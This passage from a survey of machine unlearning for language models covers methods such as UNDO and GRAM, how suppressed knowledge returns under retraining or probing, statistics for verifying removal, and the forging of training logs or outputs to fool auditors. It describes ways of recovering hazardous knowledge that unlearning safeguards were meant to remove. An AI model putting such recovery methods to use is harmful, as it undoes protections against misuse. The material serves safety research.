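Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 produces a completely new network. The researchers then distilled the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy regained at least 95% of its performance on the material to keep, or had gone through the training data once.

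A larger α made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing the model then took more computation. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 to have a noticeable effect. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation. That reduction is modest, but retraining also requires labels for all the training data, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of it.

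The random weights probably destroy less than the name suggests. When comparing UNDO with other methods, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.1, which keeps 40% of each old weight and adds 6% of a random one. If the old and random weights are of similar size, the part kept is still nearly seven times as large as the noise. In a test on WMDP, they used no noise and only shrank every weight by a quarter. Stone and Jupp's work on shrinking weights implies that this step alone loses no information. Most of the removal must therefore happen during the repair, and no calculation shows how much information about the forget set survives it.

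The WMDP test used Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained Google model. UNDO slowed the return of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge under seven kinds of retraining. However, MMLU scores fell by almost five points on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to retraining and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with a longer run.

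### Moving the weights far away

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) asked what distinguishes unlearned models that relearn quickly from those that don't. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain for comparison. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, chosen to be unusual because a model recognises typical ones even without training on them. A model that had not been trained on the unusual pictures got slightly under half of them right.

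Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the level of a model never trained on them. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy on those pictures returned to nearly 100% for some methods but did not change for the never-trained model. The unlearned models that recovered must therefore have kept what they had learned.

The models that relearned the forgotten data most easily had weights very close to the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. They also mixed the original weights with those of other models in different proportions and tested the results. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained model, but not between the original and a model unlearned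 with SCRUB, one of the methods whose models relearned easily.

They cite related evidence that storing a language model's weights less precisely was enough to bring back unlearned knowledge. They suspect that unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding returned them to their old values. Their own image models didn't show this effect.

One of their proposed methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Another rewards distance directly:

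Loss = Loss_retain − a × ‖w_new − w_original‖

Both methods resisted relearning far better than earlier ones, including TAR, which added no protection in these experiments. But the most resistant models were also the least accurate on new images. The experiments covered only image classifiers. The repair step also needs the retain set, which for a language model can contain trillions of words.

A short distance is a useful warning that the knowledge may remain, but a long one can't establish removal, because a loss that rewards distance could in principle produce changes that leave the knowledge intact, such as reordering the neurons. The relearning tests suggest that this didn't happen here, so the case for these methods depends on those tests. The methods aren't guaranteed by design to meet any of the definitions, but like distillation they need no preparation before the original training.

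*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) extends the idea by repeatedly mixing the weights with random ones. If each round replaced a tenth of every weight, 12% of the original would remain after 20 rounds and almost nothing after 100. With enough rounds, the weights become equivalent to those of an untrained network. This removes the forget set's influence along with everything else the model learned, so the training that follows is retraining from scratch.

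### A detachable part for each topic

If developers know in advance which topics they may need to remove, they can train the model to learn each one in a separate part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, introduces a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each MLP layer has a large general part and a small module for each sensitive topic, and the model adds together the outputs of whichever parts are switched on.

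Training on general text updates the general part and the other shared weights. The general part and the virology module both help to predict the next word in virology text, but training on that text always updates the module and only sometimes updates the general weights. Most of what is specific to virology should therefore end up in the module. Deleting the module removes that knowledge, and keeping the module gives a version for trusted users. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 possible versions.

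Roland and colleagues score each version by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the version predicts text on a topic as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. They first tested GRAM on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The last column of the table shows the scores after brief retraining on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
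|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate models on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a frozen model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models trained without a topic still score 0.78 on it, because they learn most of the vocabulary and grammar from other stories. Removal should therefore bring a model's score down to about 0.78, not zero. GRAM comes very close to this target both before and after retraining, but retraining brings MaxEnt's score almost back to that of an ordinary model.

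A more realistic experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. Tests with models of up to five billion weights showed the same pattern, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed topics. However, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those topics than the smaller ones.

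The retraining attack in these larger experiments used only about half a million tokens per topic. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect that retraining on much more data would partly restore the knowledge, even in a model trained on filtered data.

### How close GRAM comes to a guarantee

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as freezing the general weights while the model learns from virology text, but in the experiments the freezing was only partial. Virology text still updated the general weights half the time in the 800-million-weight model, and the topic stories did so 30% of the time. Some of what the model learned from these texts can therefore remain after the module is removed, so the evidence that GRAM matches a never-trained model comes only from tests.

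Stricter isolation lowered the scores on both removed topics and general stories. When the sensitive topics never updated the general weights, the score was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general stories, compared with 0.89 and 0.97 when they always did. The isolation was still incomplete, because half of the training on general stories ran with a random module switched on, which let the module's contents influence the general weights. The general weights would depend on general text alone only if the sensitive topics never updated them and general training never ran with a module on, in which case deleting a module would be exact unlearning.

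A simpler design already has this property. The developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each sensitive topic. Removing an adapter leaves a model that never trained on its topic, provided the general text contained nothing about it. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight experiment, this design did about as well as GRAM. It did worse when several adapters were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules combined without loss.

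Imperfect labels weaken the adapter design's guarantee. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, so filtering and the adapter design treated unlabelled virology papers as general text. Both scored 0.85 on the removed topics, while GRAM scored 0.60. GRAM trains on unlabelled text with every module switched on. The researchers think a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of the knowledge in the unlabelled virology papers, but they haven't tested this directly. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss the documents that look least like the rest.

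GRAM requires a list of topics, labels for at least part of the data and a modified network before training begins. It therefore suits topics a developer can anticipate, such as virology, but not later requests, such as a novelist asking two years afterwards for her profile to be removed. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent research that isolates many individual facts, though at a single model size.

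The GRAM researchers also acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. They measured how well the models predict text but not whether the models can carry out tasks, and they don't know whether the separation survives instruction tuning. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

### Whether removal is possible or necessary

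*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. It puts gradient ascent and NPO in the first group and RMU in the second, but argues that gradient ascent and its variants suppress knowledge despite being meant to remove it.

Part of Ren and colleagues' evidence comes from models that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors. When a prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author, the model often failed to answer either. Before unlearning, the activations for forgotten, retained and never-seen authors looked similar. Afterwards, those for forgotten authors differed from the other two, which still looked alike. A model that had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors should process them like never-seen ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that the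 forgotten material had become a signal to behave as if ignorant.

Whether true removal is achievable remains an open question. No theory guarantees it for language models, and no experiment can conclusively confirm it. The difficulty may come from the entangled way in which models store knowledge, and researchers may need ways to trace which weights a document affected and reverse only those changes. One experiment casts doubt on the tracing step, because changing randomly chosen parts of a model worked as well as changing the parts that supposedly held the knowledge.

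This pessimism is justified for finished models but too broad for models whose developers planned for deletion, since SISA and removable adapters don't require tracing knowledge in the weights. The obstacles for these models are the extra resources required and the need to plan before training.

Ren and colleagues also question whether removal is always necessary. They argue that many commercial products only need the model to stop reproducing the material "under expected usage conditions", so a developer may reasonably prefer suppression. Suppression takes fewer resources, works on existing models and doesn't require anyone to have predicted the removal request. They expect data protection law to demand stronger guarantees, but suggest that controlling the output may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

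The argument is convincing for cases like Copilot's copied code, where the complaint was about what the tool printed. It is less convincing for harmful knowledge, because attackers don't keep to expected usage. It is weakest once a developer has published the weights, because the developer can then no longer monitor requests or repair a failed safeguard.

A developer worried about misuse may still want suppression as well as removal, since only suppression made it harder for O'Brien and colleagues' models to use biological information supplied in the prompt.

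## What a verifier must show under each definition

A developer who has trained a model with one of these methods may still have to convince a regulator, or the person who requested the removal, that it worked. Showing that knowledge survived is much easier than showing that it is gone, because one successful recovery proves suppression, as long as the attack didn't teach the model the answer. Failed attempts prove removal only if together they include every attack the definition covers.

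Suppose a verifier retrains the hardened model on other novelists' birthplaces, and the model then names Valparaíso. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the verifier tests a few hundred held-out facts in the same way. If the model gets 70% of four-option questions right, where guessing would give 25%, the weights must have held many of the answers, however many earlier attacks failed. If the model stays at 25%, the verifier has learned only that this attack failed. The failure is stronger evidence of removal if the same attack succeeds on a model known to still contain the facts it fails to state, which is why Deeb and Roger tried theirs on a model whose first layers still held the birthdays.

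### What 300 clean answers prove

Suppose a verifier sends a model 300 different prompts about the forget set, and none of the answers leaks anything. If the model leaked on 1% of such prompts, the probability of seeing no leaks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no leaks.

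This limit applies only to prompts of the kind the verifier drew at random. A test of three hundred plain questions doesn't measure what someone could learn by rewording a question until it works. In the Microsoft study, that kind of questioning revealed far more than plain questions in other languages did. Even with a leak rate just under 1%, a service that answers a million plain questions could leak almost 10,000 times.

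Deployed models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If an answer leaks in 1% of samples, the probability that it appears at least once in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Most benchmarks would miss this leak because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word.

To measure this, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of k answers to each question. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, the score is the probability of at least one leak among the k answers. They generate n = 200 answers per question, count the number c that leak, and estimate:

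Leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those selections that contain no leak. This gives steadier results than generating k answers once. The table shows averages over TOFU questions for a small Llama model. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
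|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 89% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | 84% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 11% | 55% |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 4% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 17% | 62% |

NPO's 75% overstates what the model kept, because the never-trained model reaches 62% by guessing (and perhaps through some generous judging). Only the difference of 12 percentage points is evidence that the NPO model kept something. In another test, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the news article gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

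RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly searches for leaking answers during unlearning and adds them to the forget set. Its 4% is an excellent result if the aim is non-disclosure. But the never-trained model's figure is 62%, so an observer could easily tell the two models apart, and RULE fails the stricter test of indistinguishability.

A verifier should also test every sampling setting available to users, because the setting can affect whether forgotten information appears. Top-p, for example, limits the model to the most probable words. At a low top-p, the NPO model gave the name of an author it had been trained to forget as Amos Golan, the same wrong name that the never-trained model gave. Without the limit, one of its 128 answers contained the correct name, Moshe Ben-David.

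### Claims and refutations

The table sets out what a verifier has to establish for non-disclosure and for each of the four definitions of removal.

| Standard | Claim to prove | Access needed | Reference needed | Finding that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | The model reveals the fact in at most an agreed share of answers to stated kinds of prompt | Prompts and the settings users have | None, unless lucky guesses should not count | A leak rate clearly above the limit |
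| Match with a never-trained model | The procedure produces each possible model about as often as retraining would | The procedure, the training data and records of the run | Retrained models, or a mathematical proof | A test that tells unlearned from retrained models better than ε and δ allow |
| No information in the weights | The final weights don't depend on which answer was true | The weights | Models taught different answers, or independent facts with a known guessing rate | Recovery of held-out answers more often than by guessing |
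| Absence from activations | No permitted reader finds the fact on the stated prompts | Activations of the unlearned model, and of the original to check the reader | A never-trained model, or facts nobody could guess | A reader that beats its result on the never-trained model |
| High recovery cost | No method is much cheaper than teaching the fact to a never-trained model | Whatever an attacker would have | A never-trained model, to measure the teaching cost | One clearly cheaper recovery |

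Testing alone can nearly settle two of these claims. For non-disclosure, testing enough random prompts can bring the limit on the disclosure rate as low as the verifier likes. For activations, the verifier needs to search only the permitted readers and prompts. Both claims are easier to test because they are narrow, and neither rules out recovering the knowledge by other means. The remaining three cover every possible observer or attack, so proving them requires an argument about how the developer made the model.

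SISA's design supplies an argument that its procedure matches retraining from scratch. Proving such a match also proves the claims about activations and how hard the fact is to recover, as well as the claim about the weights if the retain set doesn't contain the fact. Refuting one of these claims can also refute the match. For example, if further training on independent facts brings back held-out answers that the retain set doesn't contain, the knowledge was still in the weights and the procedure doesn't match retraining from scratch.

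### Verdicts on the four models

Since two of the definitions concern procedures, the verdicts in those columns apply to whatever procedure produced each model.

| Model | Non-disclosure | Match with never-trained | No information in weights | Absence from activations | High recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Pass on ordinary questions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Scrambled | Pass on ordinary questions | Fail | Probably fail | May pass | Probably fail |
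| Hardened | Pass on ordinary questions | Fail | Fail | Probably fail | Depends on the methods counted |
| Never-trained | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The refusing model has only learned to apologise. Its activations probably still encode "Valparaíso" until late in the computation, and a little retraining should make it give that answer.

The definitions give different results for the scrambled model. Its noise immediately distinguishes it from a never-trained model, but could also let it pass the activation test while still retaining its facts, as RMU models can. Only an attempt to recover the facts from this particular model could confirm that they remain.

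The hardened model fails the information definition because its weights still contain the fact it hides. Under the definition based on recovery effort, the result depends on whether the verifier counts probes as well as retraining. The model would pass if no method could recover the fact with little effort.

The never-trained model passes every test here partly because three of the columns use it as the baseline. It could fail the non-disclosure test if it happened to guess correctly, and the information test if the birthplace could be inferred from the retain set.

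### The same weights from different data

Suppose a company hands over a model and says it retrained the model without Halvorsen's profile. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that nobody can prove this by inspecting the weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

At each training step, the program computes how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Two different batches can have almost the same average, so for each batch that contained the profile, the company may be able to find another batch without it that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way.

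The company could then leave the model alone and edit the training log, which lists the saved weights and the batch used at each step, so that the profile never appears in it. A verifier who recomputes the steps will find that they match, within the small tolerance allowed for differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and it defeats checks of both the log and the final weights.

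Large batches make forging easier. If σ² measures how much individual examples differ in their effect on the weights, the average effect of b random examples differs from the overall average by:

Expected squared difference = σ² / b

For a batch of 1,000 examples, this is a thousandth of its value for a single example, so any two large batches change the weights almost identically. The experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and the forger had to replace batches containing one particular image. With batches of 1,000, the recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by about one part in a million on the researchers' scale. Even when the replacements came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below one part in ten thousand.

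"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that an auditor must check that the company ran that algorithm. It suggests using verifiable computation, which proves what data went into a calculation. But a company could run the calculation correctly on forged batches, so the auditor would also have to control where the data came from.

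The argument is convincing about single models and agrees with Ginart and colleagues' definition, which also concerns procedures. The further claim that forging invalidates approximate unlearning is too strong. Honest retraining draws its batches at random and would almost never pick the ones a forger selects, so leaving a model unchanged doesn't generally give the same distribution of models as honest retraining.

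Forging a training log is easiest when an example resembles many others, as handwritten digits do. Halvorsen's profile, by contrast, is the only source for her birthplace. If a model said to have been retrained without it confidently answers "Valparaíso" and gets many similar facts right, a tidy log is weak evidence that the profile was removed. Inspecting a model can therefore expose a false claim of deletion, but it can't prove that deletion took place.

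Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proves that under certain assumptions, the chance that a random data point could stand in for a given one approaches zero as the tolerance tightens. False claims are therefore detectable in principle. Forging can still be possible in practice, because a forger can search many large batches and a verifier can't set the tolerance below the differences in results between computers. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses cryptographic proofs to show that a company followed the unlearning procedure, without revealing the company's data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks.

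Even a perfect audit proves only that the company left out the listed documents, and copies of them may remain in the retain set.

### When the company controls the answers

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sorts verification methods into those that examine a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters. Behavioural methods need less access but rely on outputs that the company under investigation can alter.

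Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, demonstrate the problem on image classifiers. For requests to remove particular images, their system left the model unchanged. It detected those images and returned stored predictions typical of images the model had never seen, which fooled output-based verifiers 97.7% of the time. For requests to remove a whole class, they changed only the model's last layer and succeeded 97.0% of the time.

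The proposed verifier compares the original and unlearned models' activations. It uses four measures, such as whether an image still has the same nearest neighbours, and requires at least two of them to change more for the deleted images than for similar images the model should keep. It correctly classified 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of image requests, and rejected more than 99% of the forgeries.

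This is useful for detecting a company that did nothing, but activations can change in a targeted way without the knowledge being removed. The scrambled model's activations change dramatically whenever Halvorsen comes up, so it would probably pass. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the verifier's software reads activations from the model the company really submitted, and leave it to others to guarantee that.

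### Testing the scores themselves

A verifier who relies on a benchmark score needs to know how often the score is right. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 common scores on more than 450 models with known training histories, all based on Llama 3.2 1B. Thirty had learned the profiles of 20 TOFU authors in various formats, such as biographies and reworded questions. Another 30 had trained on similar material without those profiles. About 400 more had gone through unlearning with one of eight methods.

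Faithfulness was measured as the probability that a score ranks a model with the knowledge above a model without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Robustness was tested by taking unlearned models that had passed according to a score and checking whether two interventions changed that result.

One intervention was to retrain the unlearned models on the forgotten profiles. Retraining itself teaches the answers, so the researchers compared the gain with that of a model that had not been trained on the profiles before. A result of 1 means that the unlearned models gained no more than this comparison model, and 0.5 means that they gained about twice as much. The other was to store the weights less precisely, which can't add knowledge. Here, 1 means that the score showed no return of the knowledge.

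| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness to retraining | Robustness to rounding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the answer | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Membership test based on loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, measures how little of a correct answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio, the basis of TOFU's forget quality, was the best at separating trained from untrained models. But the unlearned models that passed this test regained the knowledge more than twice as fast as a model never trained on it learned it.

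These two results are consistent because the faithfulness test includes no unlearned models. Every model in it either learned the profiles normally or never saw them. An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge without showing the usual signs of it, and a score that distinguishes the first two kinds of model can miss this. High faithfulness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a useful score.

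The study covers one small model and facts learned by fine-tuning, so the ranking could differ for hazardous knowledge learned during original training. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers and also found that no single measure captured everything that mattered.

Dorna and colleagues also ranked the unlearning methods. Gradient difference scored highest for forgetting, at 0.97 on a combined scale where the never-trained model scored 0.31, but its privacy score was close to zero because it had so obviously overshot that model's level. SimNPO, which scored 0.32 on the same scale, ranked first overall. The order changed under other reasonable ways of combining the scores, which is a good reason to distrust such rankings.

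### A graded scale

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* proposes three levels of unlearning. Behavioural suppression, the lowest, stops the model from giving the information in response to ordinary prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it. True forgetting makes the model equivalent, in both activations and outputs, to one that was never trained on the data.

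The survey matches each level to an attacker. Suppression works against casual users who can only send prompts. Attenuation makes recovery harder for someone who also knows the type of model and the unlearning method the developer used. Only true forgetting protects against someone who has the weights. On this basis, the survey recommends suppression for copyrighted text, attenuation for personal data and true forgetting for hazardous knowledge.

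The scale usefully shows that greater access calls for stronger evidence, but it combines several properties that can vary independently into a single ranking. The scrambled model might reach the middle level when judged by its activations, even if its weights still hold every fact. The survey also sets no threshold for how much weakening counts as attenuation.

*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a discussion between researchers and data protection regulators. The participants start from the purpose of unlearning. They warn that suppressing outputs is no substitute for removal when it matters what a model was trained on, and that removing data and retraining doesn't guarantee suitable outputs. They said that, as of July 2025, developers mostly relied on filters and weren't routinely using exact or approximate unlearning.

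### Deleting personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, it considers when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside data protection law (EDPB, 2024). The opinion gives developers a legal standard to aim for, though it isn't specifically a test of unlearning.

The EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and the available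 technology.

The opinion's standard is closest to the definition based on how much effort recovery takes. However, it doesn't compare that effort with the effort of teaching a new model, so it doesn't matter that a single birthplace is easy to teach. It also applies to each person separately, so an excellent average over thousands of people would not be enough if Halvorsen's profile remained easy to extract.

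The verdict also depends on who has access to the model. The EDPB expects authorities to consider a wider range of attacks for a public model than for one that only a company's employees can use. It notes that measures aimed at outputs may do nothing to stop someone who has the model itself from extracting information directly. A published version of the refusing model would probably fail, since extracting the birthplace takes little effort.

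The opinion also says that passing tests against known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". But the company has to demonstrate compliance. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company has failed in its legal duty, even when nobody has recovered anything from the model.

A low likelihood of extraction still wouldn't prove that the company stopped using the profile. If Halvorsen asked for that, the standard is a match with a model that was never trained on the profile, and the evidence has to come from an audit of the procedure.

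### Copyright

When a publisher objects that a model reproduces a book, the verifier must show that the model no longer outputs the text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues test this with songs and books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026). They give a model 100 characters of a work and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. They count a passage as extractable if this probability is at least 0.1%. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once. By calculating the probability directly, the verifier avoids generating all those samples.

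A model that passes should still know things about the work. For example, one test question asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, and a model that has stopped reciting the book should still answer "cupboard under the stairs". Meeting the no-information definition here would require removing far more than the publisher asked for.

Deleting the official copy of a work may also remove too little. Jha and colleagues found fragments of the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The lyrics also appeared in a computer program and a restaurant review. They then collected forget sets for 50 works with a standard keyword search and applied SimNPO to six models. The number of extractable passages fell by 21% on average in those works, and by 23% in works the models were supposed to keep. Using the exact test passages as the forget set suppressed them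 almost completely, but again damaged other works and some general abilities.

A verifier should therefore test other works and factual questions alongside the requested text. If a publisher objects to the training itself, only an audit of the data and procedure is relevant, as with Halvorsen's complaint.

### Hazardous knowledge

If a company keeps its model's weights on its own servers, non-disclosure may be an adequate standard, as long as the verifier tests it with adaptive questioning, many samples and any fine-tuning the company offers. The company also has to protect the weights, because theft would give an attacker the same access as an open release.

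An open release requires a stricter standard. Łucki and colleagues, cited in the survey on cyber defence, raised an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights. The verifier needs evidence that the weights contain no usable information, or that recovering the knowledge takes about as much effort as teaching it.

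According to the survey, no method it reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. For an open release, the strongest evidence currently available is a record that the developer filtered out the hazardous material before training, backed by retraining tests from several independent teams. Even then, the developer needs an estimate of what it would take to teach the model the material.
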